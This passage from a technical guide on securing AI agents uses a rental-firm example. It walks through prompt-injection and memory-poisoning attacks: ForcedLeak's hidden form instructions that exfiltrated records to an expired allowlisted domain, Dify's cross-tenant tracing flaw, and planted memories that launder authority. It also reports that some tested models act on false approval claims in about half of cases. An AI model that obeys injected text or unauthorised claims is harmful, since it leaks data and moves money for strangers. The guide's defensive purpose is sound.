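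A stronger goal would limit the model to the tenants that the present task needs. Call this set S, with S ⊆ E(p). Every row returned must then belong to a tenant in S, whatever calls the model makes. For the complaint at the smallest subsidiary, S contains one tenant and the reach falls from 2,500 bookings to 50. The firm can also define S by record instead of by tenant, which would reduce the reach to the single booking.

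To meet this goal, something other than the model has to set S before the model reads any outside text. A clerk could choose the customer on an ordinary screen. The holding company's software could name the subsidiary when it opens a session. But if the caller is the holding company's own agent, a model is choosing the tenant again, this time on the company's side. The firm would then need to issue a separate credential for each subsidiary and ask the company to give its agent only one at a time.

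The agent should receive a short-lived token that covers only S. If it also holds the broader credential, it can get a new token for any other subsidiary. A token for S alone works much like Hardy's capability, while one that covers four subsidiaries is closer to the compiler's licence at Tymshare.

When the task really changes, a person should approve the new scope outside the conversation, and the agent should start with an empty context. Otherwise the first subsidiary's bookings will still be in the model's context while it writes to the second. The log should record S for every query, because nobody can tell from a list of tables like Fandaqah's whether a query read data outside the task.

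These limits slow some legitimate work. The holding company's finance director may want to compare all four subsidiaries, but a tool limited to one subsidiary won't allow it. The firm could let the director open a session that gives the agent access to all four subsidiaries' data until it ends, or it could have an ordinary program calculate the four totals and give the agent only those. The second option seems better for routine comparisons, because a hijacked agent could then reveal four numbers instead of 2,500 bookings.

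### A missing check in a shared agent platform

Unlike the leaks in the experiment, a failure in Dify went beyond the entitlement. Dify is an open-source platform on which companies build chatbots and agents, and many of its customers share one cloud service. *DifyTap* (Shani and Zaban, 2026), research for the security company Zafran, describes four vulnerabilities, three of which let one customer of that service affect another.

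One of these was in tracing, a monitoring feature. A developer can have Dify send a copy of every message and reply in an application to an outside service that measures speed and cost. The part of Dify that stores this setting required a login but did not check whether the application belonged to the caller's organisation. An attacker could therefore set up tracing on another customer's application and receive a copy of its conversations from then on. This worked for any application the attacker could open as a visitor, including all public ones.

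The login did little to restrict this. Anyone could register for Dify's cloud service for free, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41947 Detail* (an entry in the US government's vulnerability database). An adversary model that assumed account holders could be trusted would have excluded the attacker.

A second flaw was in the preview of uploaded documents. Dify checked that the file was a document but not who owned it, so any account holder with a file's identifier could read its first 3,000 characters. The identifiers are long and random, but Shani and Zaban note that they can leak, for example from a browser's history. MCP's guidance warns against the same mistake with handles.

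Shani and Zaban first reported a flaw to Dify in December 2025. Dify released a partial fix in version 1.14.2 in May 2026 and a full fix in version 1.15.0. NVD lists the tracing flaw only in versions before 1.14.2. Zafran sells vulnerability-management products and has an interest in drawing attention to vulnerabilities, but the NVD entry confirms the missing ownership check. Neither source reports that anyone used the flaw to steal data.

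An attacker could exploit the tracing flaw without deceiving a language model. Neither removing the tenant field from the agent's tools nor filtering database queries would have prevented this, because the data left through a monitoring setting. The assumption that all data leaves through one controlled path is therefore the hardest of the four for a firm to verify. The rental firm has to check that the caller owns what it asks for on every settings page, file preview, log and monitoring service around its agent.

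Services that hold no customer records can also connect customers to one another. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a flaw that Check Point Research found in the isolated environments where ChatGPT runs code. Environments belonging to different accounts could not contact each other directly, but they could all reach the same internal store of software packages and read notes that other environments had attached there. Nobody had considered this store a path between one customer's text and another customer's agent. In a demonstration, the researchers used the notes to send instructions to a victim's session and receive the victim's email in return. OpenAI has since closed that route.

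## Text and memories that come from outsiders

Many people whose text reaches an agent have no account with the operator. They send emails, fill in public forms, open issues on public code repositories or publish web pages, and the agent reads what they wrote while it works for someone else. Token checks and tenant filters do little to stop them, because the agent calls the server from an employee's session, with the employee's permissions.

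### From a public form to a refund

Suppose a stranger fills in the rental firm's public form, and a clerk later asks the agent to work through the morning's tickets. The stranger's text crosses four trust boundaries on its way to a refund:

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Whose permissions then apply | What the firm can check there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form to ticket system | The text and a claimed name | The stranger's: open a ticket | Length, volume and attachments |
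| Ticket system to model | The text, alongside the clerk's request | The clerk's, for every tool in the session | Whether the session needs all the clerk's permissions |
| Model to tools | A call with a booking number, an amount and an account | The clerk's | Where each value came from |
| Tools to the outside world | A payment, an email or a web request | None; the firm may be unable to reverse it | The destination, and whether a person approved it |

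When the ticket enters the model's context, the stranger effectively gains permissions that nobody decided to grant. Until then, the stranger can only open a ticket. Afterwards, the stranger's text can influence calls made under the clerk's login, and the booking system receives what looks like an ordinary staff request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts, but here the agent acts on the clerk's behalf while relying on text a stranger wrote.

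Strangers with a genuine claim need a way to identify themselves. The firm can send a one-time code to the phone number or email address already on the booking, but should never use one given in the ticket, because the sender chose it. When the sender returns the code, the server can open a session that covers only that booking. An ordinary program should run this check rather than the model, because the sender writes the text that the model reads. A returned code shows that the sender controls the phone number or email address, but it is no evidence that the generator was broken.

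### ForcedLeak

Salesforce's Agentforce is a platform for building agents that work with a company's customer database. Many Agentforce customers also use Web-to-Lead, a public form that adds prospective buyers, or leads, to that database. In July 2025, the security company Noma reported ForcedLeak, a way to steal data through this form. ForcedLeak scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws.

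The Hacker News (2025) describes the attack from Noma's report. The attacker put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent an ordinary question about incoming leads, it followed both the request and the hidden instructions. It searched the database for sensitive lead information and sent this to the attacker's domain as a PNG image. The attacker was only allowed to submit a form, but used the access of whoever processed the leads.

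A list of permitted domains should have stopped the data from leaving, but one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. An adversary entry for this system might have ruled out an attacker who can receive data at an approved address, but that would have been safe only if somebody kept the domain registration renewed. A firm that keeps such a list should therefore record an owner and an expiry date for every domain on it.

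Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* dates the enforcement to 8 September 2025 and notes that administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. Salesforce described the list as a defence that applies after an injection has succeeded. The list blocks one route for sending data out, but the model can still follow a stranger's instructions inside the database.

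Salesforce had also begun to require human confirmation for more actions, including cancelling an order, resetting a password and updating a customer's contact details, according to its *Security Advisories* for August 2025. The advisories don't mention ForcedLeak. The actions they name all create or change something, so requiring confirmation for them would not have stopped an attack that read records and sent out an image.

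Noma demonstrated the attack, and The Hacker News does not report any theft from a Salesforce customer. The problem probably extends beyond Salesforce. Itay Ravia, who heads Aim Labs, called ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak, a flaw Aim Labs found in a Microsoft product, and said that many other agent platforms were susceptible.

Public code repositories pose a similar risk. Anyone who registers can usually open an issue, and a developer's agent may read it while holding a token that also covers the company's private code. If the rental firm publishes part of its booking software, the agent that sorts issues should have a token for the public repository only. Then nothing written in an issue can lead the agent to private code.

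### Labels that follow the text

ForcedLeak worked because the system did not keep track of which text came from the form once the model had read it. A source label keeps track of where text came from. Ordinary code attaches the label when the text arrives, based on the channel it came through, so a public ticket that claims to come from the finance director gets the same label as any other public ticket.

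The rental firm could use three levels of integrity, meaning how far it trusts the source: 0 for outsiders, 1 for partners and 2 for its own staff and records. When a model reads several texts and writes something new, the result takes the lowest level among them:

integrity(result) = min(integrity of every text the model read)

A summary that draws on the refund policy (trust level 2) and a public ticket (level 0) gets level 0, because any phrase in it may have come from the ticket. Summarising it again doesn't raise the level. A person with authority over the matter can raise it. For example, a clerk who phones the customer and confirms an account number should raise the level of that number but leave the rest of the ticket at 0.

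A separate label records who may read each text. The result may go only to people who are allowed to read all the inputs:

readers(result) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

If only staff and partner A may read A's bookings, and only staff and partner B may read B's, then only staff may read a reply that draws on both. ForcedLeak broke a rule of this kind by sending records meant for staff to a domain that an outsider controlled. An integrity label alone would not have caught an accidental leak of the same records.

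A level of 0 should still let the agent summarise a ticket for a clerk, sort it or suggest which booking it concerns. It should block payments, messages to new addresses, changes to bank details or permissions, and any command that runs code. It should also block edits to the agent's standing instructions, which would affect every later task. The firm can hold any of these blocked actions for a person's approval instead of refusing it.

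#### A refund with mixed labels

Someone files a public ticket saying that a generator arrived broken and asking for the refund to go to a new bank account. A clerk tells the agent to handle the ticket. The model reads the clerk's request (2), the booking record (2) and the ticket (0), and proposes a refund of $180 to the account in the ticket.

If the firm labels the context as a whole, the proposal gets the label min(2, 2, 0) = 0 and the server blocks it. The server would also block a legitimate refund to the account that paid for the booking, because the ticket is in the context in both cases.

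The firm can instead label each value in the call with a trust level. The amount comes from the booking record, so it has level 2. The account appears only in the ticket, so it has level 0. The refund tool requires level 2 for accounts, so the server can refuse the call or replace the account with the one that paid.

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) compared labelling the whole context with labelling each value, using scripted tests of payments, emails, file access and web requests. Labelling the whole context blocked all 13 legitimate actions that involved a mixture of trusted and untrusted text. Labelling each value allowed nine of those actions and still stopped all 13 values supplied by the attacker.

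The researchers also ran a live model on six banking tasks, in a setup that made it trust the output of its tools. Refusing bad calls and repairing them both stopped every attack, but the agent completed two of the original tasks when the system refused bad calls and four when it repaired them. The trusted payment details came from the benchmark's answers. A real firm would have to get them from its invoices or bank and label them correctly.

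Checking each value still leaves the decision open to influence. Suppose the ticket leads the model to refund $180 to the account that paid, even though the generator worked. Both values have level 2, so the call passes, but the only reason for the refund has level 0. The rental firm needs either independent evidence of the fault, such as an inspection when the machine comes back, or a clerk who takes responsibility for the decision.

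### Planning without reading the outside text

A label for the whole context blocks so much because one model reads everything. Some designs split the work so that the model that chooses the steps never reads text from outsiders. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to find the booking for a ticket and draft a reply:

1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and the list of tools, and writes out the steps.
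2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns the booking number.
3. An ordinary program carries out the steps, keeps a label on each value and checks the labels before each call.

A hostile ticket can make the reading model return the wrong booking number, but it can't add a refund to the plan. The server still has to check that the sender is allowed to see the booking, because the attacker may have chosen the number.

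CaMeL works this way, but Li and colleagues found that it makes agents slower and that they complete fewer tasks. Fides, another such design, tracks integrity and secrecy labels through a sequence of tool calls and blocks calls that break a policy, according to Ouyang and Hou. They consider it the strongest published defence with fixed rules, but it discards its labels at the end of each run.

Public tickets are hard for these designs to handle because the plan often depends on what the ticket contains, and "Deal with this ticket" gives the planning model almost nothing to work with. Staff could write a fixed plan for each of a few ticket types, such as a broken machine, a late delivery or a question about an invoice, and the reading model would choose the type. A stranger could then influence which plan runs but could not write a new one. Tickets that fit none of the types would go to a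 clerk, so the firm would lose some of the flexibility it bought the agent for.

It is unclear how many companies run such designs in production. The results for CaMeL and Fides come from benchmarks. Salesforce responded to injection by adding confirmations and a list of trusted addresses, which a vendor can do without redesigning how its agents plan.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that a reviewer can apply to a design on paper. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces the wording, under which an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

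- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If an agent needs all three properties, a person should supervise it, for example by approving its actions, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

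Meta's example is an assistant called Email-Bot, which reads new mail from anyone, searches the user's old mail and sends replies. It has all three properties. So did the agent in ForcedLeak, and so does the rental agent when it handles a public ticket. Without access to bookings, the rental agent could sort tickets and send standard replies, but it couldn't answer most questions. If it kept that access but couldn't send messages or make payments, it could look up the booking and draft a reply for a clerk. This seems the better starting point, and its main drawback is the time it takes the clerk.

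The clerk's approval gives little protection if the clerk sees only the agent's summary, because a stranger's ticket may have influenced it. The approval screen should take the amount and the account directly from the booking system and show the original ticket next to them. It should appear only for actions that matter, since a clerk who confirms 200 harmless steps a day will probably stop reading them.

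The diagram that accompanies the rule labels the overlap of any two properties "Safe". That label is too strong, because the rule, as written, is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences. An agent with no private data could still send insulting emails in the firm's name to any address a stranger supplied.

The rule also counts properties within a single session, but an attack can span several sessions if the agent has a memory. Suppose the rental agent reads a public ticket and saves a note about it in one session, where it has no power to pay anyone. In a later session, the agent reads the note, opens the bookings and issues a refund, without reading anything directly from outside the firm. Each session satisfies the rule, yet the stranger's ticket may have caused the refund. The firm should treat a note as untrustworthy input unless it knows where the note came from.

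### Memory as a delayed channel

A note can stay in an agent's memory for weeks after the conversation in which the agent saved it. By the time the note causes harm, the log of the current session may contain only an employee's ordinary request and a trusted memory. The employee who relies on the note may also not be the one whose session created it.

*SAFE-Mem* gives an example in which Alice asks her assistant to summarise a web review of password managers. A hidden line on the page claims that her team has approved a product called LockNest, and the assistant saves this as one of Alice's preferences. Three weeks later she asks which password manager the team should adopt, and it recommends LockNest because of an approval she never gave. The saved note contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions won't catch it. The paper uses the term "authority laundering" for cases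 like this, where a memory gains authority that its source never had.

#### How SAFE-Mem limits a stored claim

The system splits what the agent reads into separate claims and gives each claim three labels:

- Kind is how strongly the claim would bind the agent if the agent accepted it. From weakest to strongest, the kinds are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission.
- Authority is the strongest kind that the source is able to establish. A user's own message can establish a permission, and another participant in a conversation can establish an attribute. A web page, email or tool output can establish only a description.
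- Scope is the set of people over whom the source has that authority.

A claim counts only at the lower of its kind and its authority:

level(claim) = min(kind, authority)

The LockNest approval is a claim of the kind "permission", but it came from a web page. Text from a web page has only the authority of a description, so the claim counts as a description of what the page contained.

When Alice asks a question, a model that reads only her question decides what kind of claim the answer needs and whom the question concerns. The memory returns only claims whose level is high enough. If the answer needs more than a description, a claim's scope must also include the person the question concerns. Answering "What did the review say?" takes only a description, so the assistant can report the LockNest claim. "Which password manager should we roll out?" needs a preference, so the memory keeps that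 claim out of the assistant's context.

Alice can raise a claim's authority by explicitly asking the agent to remember it, but only as the kind of memory she asked for. If she tells it to keep the preferences in a document, nothing in that document can become a rule. The agent can't raise a claim's authority by writing it down itself, because anything it writes while a web page is in its context is stored in memory with the page's low authority.

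The system also refuses a tool call if an identifier, such as an account number, is missing from the user's request and appears only in memories whose trust level is too low.

#### Results and limits

*SAFE-Mem* reports tests of its system with four models on MPBench, a set of attacks on agents' memories. With GPT-5.6-terra, the share of successful attacks fell from 26.7% to 2.6%. A rival defence that withheld everything derived from outside sources did about as well, at 2.7%, but it could answer only 9.6% of requests for things users had asked the agent to remember, compared with 86.3% for *SAFE-Mem*.

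The poisoned claims were still in storage in 38% of the attack cases with that model, but retrieval kept nearly all of them out of later answers. When the researchers instead showed the model such claims with a marker limiting them to description, attack success rose to 6.2%, and with the weaker GPT-4o-mini it rose from 6.2% to 19.6%. The rental firm should therefore enforce its source labels in code.

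The protection depends on correctly recording who wrote what. In the LockNest example, the system can tell apart the words Alice typed and the page she pasted. An ordinary chat box may record both as her message, which would give the page her authority. The rental firm's clerks often paste in customers' emails, so the firm would need a separate field for that text.

Another weak point is the model's decision about whether a question needs a description or something stronger. GPT-5.6-terra agreed with human reviewers on this 94% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 85%. If the model wrongly decides that a description is enough, an outsider's claim can get through.

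The system also leaves some errors in place. When a document only suggested something about the user, the agents still repeated it as fact in about half of the cases, though this was better than with no defence. If an attacker persuades a user to save a claim, the claim gains the user's own authority. A false statement that doesn't claim anyone else's authority, such as a wrong delivery date on a web page, remains available as a description of what the page contained.

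#### When another user is the attacker

Scope matters most when several users share one memory. In a test on EHRAgent, which answers questions about patient records, a hostile user asked ordinary-looking questions that planted misleading reasoning in the shared memory. When a victim later asked about one patient, the agent tended to write code that retrieved another patient's records.

With *SAFE-Mem* in place, the agent still wrote code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, but none of it ran. The wrong patient's identifier appeared only in the attacker's memories, so the check before the tool call blocked the code. When the researchers removed the scope rule, 44.4% of the attacks ran. *SAFE-Mem* therefore stopped the attacks through a check outside the model, without making the model harder to mislead.

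Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, compared with 2% for the scope rule. This difference is a strong reason for colleagues in one hospital department to share a memory.

The scope rule doesn't fully protect the rental firm's partners, because it covers authority but not secrecy. If partner A writes that partner B's refunds should go to a new account, the system won't use that claim to pay B, because A has no authority over B. But descriptions are open to every user, so if A asks what B said last week, the scope rule doesn't prevent the memory from returning B's words. The firm should keep a separate memory for each partner, even though the agent then can't apply what it learned from one partner to another.

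#### How MemLineage tracks origin

A digital signature on each note would show who wrote it, but the agent writes most notes itself. If it summarises a hostile document, the summary carries the agent's genuine signature. Ouyang and Hou therefore designed MemLineage to also record what the agent had read when it wrote each note, and they call those earlier texts the note's parents.

Each note has a trust level from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number means less trust, the reverse of the firm's integrity levels. Each link from a parent to a note has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced it. A note inherits the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

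trust(note) = max{trust(parent) : weight > τ}

Before a sensitive action, such as a payment or an outgoing email, MemLineage checks the trust levels of the memories that led to it. In one test, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document, then in a later session saw only the summary and tried to send an email. A system that checked only signatures allowed the email, but MemLineage blocked it because it had kept the link from the summary to the document.

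MemLineage also stopped all three types of attack in Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests. Because a script fixes what the agent does, these tests show that the rules work as designed, but don't measure how often attacks succeed in practice. Ouyang and Hou also ran the two-session test with live models. GPT-5.3-codex sent the email in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and never sent it with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

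The threshold makes the defence weaker when text is summarised repeatedly. Suppose a model judges the influence of each parent and gives the first summary a weight of 0.9, then 0.7 times as much at each further step. The weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ = 0.3, the warning remains through four rounds of summarising and disappears at the fifth. When no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage treats the note as trusted by default, so every extra summary helps an attacker. It does the same with a note that the agent saves without recording any parents.

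An operator can avoid the decay by giving every text in the context a weight of 1, as Ouyang and Hou did in their main tests. This is the same as the minimum rule for integrity, and it labels some harmless notes as untrusted. A stricter setting also blocks sensitive actions that depend on a note with no parents. It blocked one of four harmless test tasks, in which a user had saved a direct reminder to send an email. For refunds, the rental firm should probably accept that some harmless requests will be blocked and have the clerk confirm them again.

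*SAFE-Mem* also tests MemLineage and reports much less favourable results. On MPBench with GPT-5.6-terra, 24.6% of attacks still succeeded, close to the rate with no defence. Much of the difference comes from what each paper counts as a successful attack. MPBench counts misleading answers, while MemLineage checks only sensitive actions and deliberately lets the agent repeat what it has read.

The hospital test is more worrying because the attack there ended in an action. With MemLineage, 88.9% of the attacks ran, probably because the attacker was a genuine user, whose notes MemLineage treats as trusted for everyone. MemLineage was designed for text from outside, so a firm whose partners share a memory would need to add a rule about whose affairs each partner's notes may govern.

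Records of origin are also useful after an attack. If the rental firm finds a hostile ticket, staff can follow the links from that ticket to every note the agent derived from it and remove those notes as well. Without the links, staff would have to search for suspicious-looking notes, and would miss any that had been laundered well enough to look normal.

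## Agents that act for other agents or other organisations

A refund request may pass through several programs before it reaches the rental firm. Suppose Dana, a site manager at partner A, asks her company's assistant to recover $180 for a generator that never arrived. The assistant passes the job to a claims sub-agent, which calls the rental firm's refund tool. The rental firm's server then checks with the courier's tracking service whether the delivery failed. Dana takes part only in the first step, which the rental firm never sees.

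### Four questions for each hop

Each step in which one party asks another to act is a hop. For every hop, a reviewer should be able to answer four questions:

| Hop | Who is calling? | For whom? | With what authority? | Who can revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana to the assistant | Dana | Partner A | Claim refunds on her site's bookings | Partner A |
| Assistant to sub-agent | The assistant | Dana | Claim one refund on one booking | Dana or partner A |
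| Sub-agent to the refund tool | The sub-agent | Dana, at partner A | The same, if the rental firm allows partner A to claim refunds | Partner A or the rental firm |
| Rental firm's server to the courier | The server | The rental firm | Read the status of one consignment | The rental firm or the courier |

The last service in a chain can often identify only its immediate caller. The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used sign-in standards, describes a four-hop chain in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). The final service receives a request from "Agent D" but no information about the person or the other agents behind it. The problem is worse when an agent uses a person's login. Members of the group behind the response report that some insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, so the logs can't show which decisions a person made.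 These reports are anecdotes, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments, describes the same practice.

The remedy is to give each agent its own identity and a token that names both the agent and the person it acts for. Token Exchange, an OAuth extension, supports this by letting an agent trade its token for a new one that records the chain of delegation so far.

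Besides the items in the table, a grant of authority should record whether the holder may act alone or only jointly with others, and whether the holder may pass the authority on. Both are on a list by Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, which Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports. The sub-agent has no authority unless Dana's grant allows the assistant to pass the job on.

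Some agents act for several people at once. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an agent in a chat channel whose twelve members have different permissions, and finds that current frameworks cannot express whose permissions apply. If the agent combines everyone's permissions, any member can claim the refunds that only Dana may claim. If it uses only the permissions that all members share, Dana can no longer claim refunds through it once a trainee joins. Partner A could instead apply the permissions of whoever made the request, as long as the chat platform, not the model, identifies that person. The shared permissions are right for anything the agent posts in the channel, because all the members can read it.

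### Delivering, approving and executing

In a chain of agents, it is easy to mistake passing on an approval for giving one. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents by three separate relations. The first records who can deliver a message to whom. The second lists the sets of people or programs whose signatures together authorise an action. The third records who can ask a tool to act, and whether the tool checks the signatures first.

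In one example, the official record shows that nobody has approved a $100 expense claim. One agent receives a message that the expense is approved and forwards it to a second agent, which can request payment. The first agent had no authority to approve the expense, and the payment tool determines whether the second agent's request moves any money.

Suppose the company requires approval from two of its three managers, X, Y and Z. The sets of signers that suffice are {X, Y}, {X, Z} and {Y, Z}. The request comes with a proof π, which contains the signed approvals, and the tool accepts it under this rule:

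valid(π) = bound(π) and fresh(π) and (the signers of π include a sufficient set)

A proof is bound if the signatures cover this particular claim and payment, so nobody can reuse an approval for a different expense. It is fresh if the signatures are recent enough. If an attacker controls only X's credential, the tool refuses to pay, even if X signs twice, because it counts each signer once. If the attacker also controls Y's credential, the proof is valid and the tool pays out the $100, because it checks the signatures and not whether the claim is true.

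Zhu and colleagues call the smallest number of signers that an attacker must compromise the authority cut:

κ = min |Q|, over all sufficient sets Q

The cut is one if a single manager can approve a payment, and two under the two-of-three rule. Requiring all three managers would raise it to three, but then one manager on holiday could hold up every payment.

This number is right only if the credentials are independent and honest managers never sign false claims. If all three managers leave their keys with the same assistant, whoever hijacks that assistant can sign for all of them, so the cut is one. If they approve claims based on an agent's summary, one hostile document could mislead two honest managers at once.

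An agent that can operate a manager's browser might press the approval button itself. Biometric Update's opinion piece *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* therefore recommends that people confirm riskier requests with something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey.

#### How models treat approvals

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick, though not every model took every test. Each task had two versions, one where the approval was genuine and one where it was not. The model saw the same text in both, so the tests measured how readily it acted on a claim of approval.

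In one test, the claim was false and the proof was invalid. Llama requested the action in 54.2% of cases, Nemotron in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude in none. The researchers had programmed the tool to refuse every request. In 257 cases, they showed the model the true record after the refusal, and it chose a safe next step every time. A company that looked only at completed payments would see no difference between these models, although the tool had to block two of them in more than half of the cases.

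The route a message took had little effect when its wording stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons between routes showed a difference of ten percentage points or more, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a large effect. When agents along the route could rewrite the message, the results varied by model. In one setting, switching routes lowered the rate of wrongly executed actions by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude, left Nemotron's unchanged and raised Llama's by 6.7. These figures don't show that shorter chains are safer, because the routes differed in several ways. The results suggest that a reviewer should check what each agent can change in a message before considering how many agents there are.

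Zhu and colleagues also tested whether proof of the sender's identity helps a model judge a claim. In one study, a signed delegation made Claude and Nemotron choose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim was false, and the increase was about the same when it was true. The models trusted the message more but were no better at telling true claims from false ones. In a separate test, a statement of verified identity left Claude's rate at 0% and Llama's at 98.3%, but lowered Nemotron's rate on false claims from 50% to zero. Extra data that gave no authority raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%. Because the responses were so erratic, the rental firm should have its server check credentials rather than rely on the model to interpret a description of them.

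There is less evidence on the authority cut. Llama was the only model in this test because the entry requirements also excluded models that were more cautious than expected. It never completed a false action when the attacker controlled too few signers and always did when the attacker controlled enough, which confirms that the mechanism works as designed. In an earlier study, Claude took the approved action in only 0.8% of genuine cases under the two-of-three rule, so requiring several approvals may also make an agent too hesitant to be useful.

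All the tasks were synthetic, and Zhu and colleagues do not claim to know how often such failures happen in real companies.

### Narrowing authority at each hop

A signed approval says what may happen, but an agent also needs a credential to make the call. The simplest practice is for the first agent to pass its own token to every sub-agent. *Delegation Without Trust* proposes a broker instead, a program that stands between the agents and their tools and issues a new, narrower token at each hop. Applied to Dana's refund, its design works like this:

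1. Partner A's platform gives the assistant and the sub-agent a workload identity each. This is a certificate that proves which program is calling, and the platform renews it automatically.
2. Dana signs in. The broker issues the assistant a token that names her as the source of the authority and allows refund claims on her site's bookings. The token works only with the assistant's certificate.
3. The assistant asks for a token for the sub-agent. The broker checks that the assistant is the rightful holder of the first token. It then issues a second one, which allows a single refund of up to $180 on one booking, expires after five minutes and works only with the sub-agent's certificate.
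4. The sub-agent claims the refund through the broker. The broker checks the token's signature, holder and limits, and whether anyone has revoked it, without consulting a model. It also records the whole chain in a log that shows any tampering.
5. If partner A revokes the assistant's token, the sub-agent's token stops working too.

The third step applies a rule called attenuation, under which authority may shrink but never grow when one party passes it to another:

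permissions(second token) ⊆ permissions(first token)

AGENTCAP, which issues a signed permission for each call, has a stricter rule. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's formal version, a delegated permission must keep the same action and resource. It cannot expire later or allow more calls, and the number of further delegations it allows must fall at each hop. Under this rule, Dana's assistant could not narrow "her site's bookings" to one booking, so it would need a permission for that booking from the start.

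The broker adds little delay. On a laptop, a check took about 2.6 microseconds and a token exchange about 5.4, far less time than any call to a language model takes. The harder work is running the identity system and deciding what each sub-agent needs.

#### Four adversaries and four frameworks

*Delegation Without Trust*, which trusts no agent's model, considers four adversaries:

- One persuades an agent to misuse authority it legitimately holds, as in the confused deputy problem.
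- Another steals a token and uses it from elsewhere.
- A third plants text that leads an agent to seek permissions its task doesn't need.
- The last takes over a sub-agent that holds more authority than its job requires.

The paper compares these threats with the default settings of three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and with MCP's authorization rules. None of the frameworks stops any of the four adversaries by default. MCP partly stops the thief, because each token names the server it is for, but it has no rule for narrowing authority from one agent to the next.

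The type of evidence behind these findings differs by system. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. They point out that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. A company that builds on one of them has to supply its own limits.

Many companies also fail to apply existing rules. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, which found that over 40% offered their tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each one authenticated callers.

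#### What the broker's results mean

In the paper's tests, the broker blocked all four adversaries, resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions in the test environment with a shared token, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker.

The size of this reduction mostly reflects how large the researchers made the tasks and the environment, because the shared token covered every action and the narrow one covered only the sub-agent's task. If the environment had contained 81,000 actions and the tasks had stayed the same, the shared token would have covered 81,000 actions and the narrow one still 1.5. The researchers acknowledge that the reduction depends on the ratio of environment size to task size, and they put more weight on the finding that a sub-agent's reach doesn't grow with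 the system. This is an advantage for a company that keeps adding tools.

The results come from a synthetic environment with no live model. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles and has not released the broker's code. The results are therefore best read as a demonstration that such a broker can work.

The average of 1.5 also applies only to the sub-agent. An attacker who hijacks Dana's assistant can claim refunds on every booking at her site, because the assistant's own token allows it. The hijacked assistant could also request the broadest permitted token for each sub-agent. Partner A can limit this by having an ordinary program set each token's scope from the booking that Dana selects.

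One attack on the broker succeeded, as expected. An attacker who could present the victim's workload identity could also use a token stolen from the victim. All holder-bound tokens have this limitation.

### Between organisations

The broker signs its tokens with a secret key, and checking them requires the same key. This works inside one company, but the rental firm could check partner A's tokens only by asking partner A's broker or by holding a copy of the key. Anyone with a copy could forge tokens.

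Public-key signatures avoid this, because the issuer signs with a private key and everyone else checks with a public one. AGENTCAP signs its permissions this way. The rental firm then has to decide whose public keys to accept, and for which claims.

#### Whose identity provider to believe

An identity provider is a service that confirms who a person or program is. The rental firm should trust partner A's provider only to confirm who works for partner A. Otherwise, that provider could sign a token for a supposed manager at partner B, and the rental firm's server would accept the signature as valid. The OpenID Foundation recommends restricting what each issuer may vouch for, including which permissions it may grant and how far others may delegate them.

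Eichholtzer's talk sets out three ways to check whether someone may act for an organisation. The rental firm could keep its own list of the people at partner A who may claim refunds, but the list will be wrong from the day Dana leaves until someone updates it. It could ask partner A each time, as online services in Finland do through a national register, but then it can't process refunds when partner A's system is down. It could also accept a signed document that the agent carries, which works without a connection, but the document may no longer reflect what partner A wants.

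#### How signed metadata works

To check a signature, the rental firm needs partner A's current public key and the web addresses of its services, which are together called metadata. According to the OpenID Foundation, agent deployments often rely on unsigned metadata and lists that staff update by hand. An attacker who can change such a list can replace a key with their own and then sign whatever they want.

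OpenID Federation, one of the foundation's own standards, replaces the list with a chain of signatures. Suppose an equipment-hire trade association agrees to serve as the trust anchor, the body whose key everyone obtains in advance:

1. Partner A publishes its metadata and signs it.
2. The association publishes a signed statement that confirms partner A's key and limits what partner A may issue.
3. When partner A's agent presents a token, the rental firm's server follows the signatures from the token to partner A and from partner A to the association.
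4. The server applies the limits, and refuses the request if any check fails.

The response warns against quietly falling back on old keys or manual settings when a check fails, since an attacker could cause the failure on purpose.

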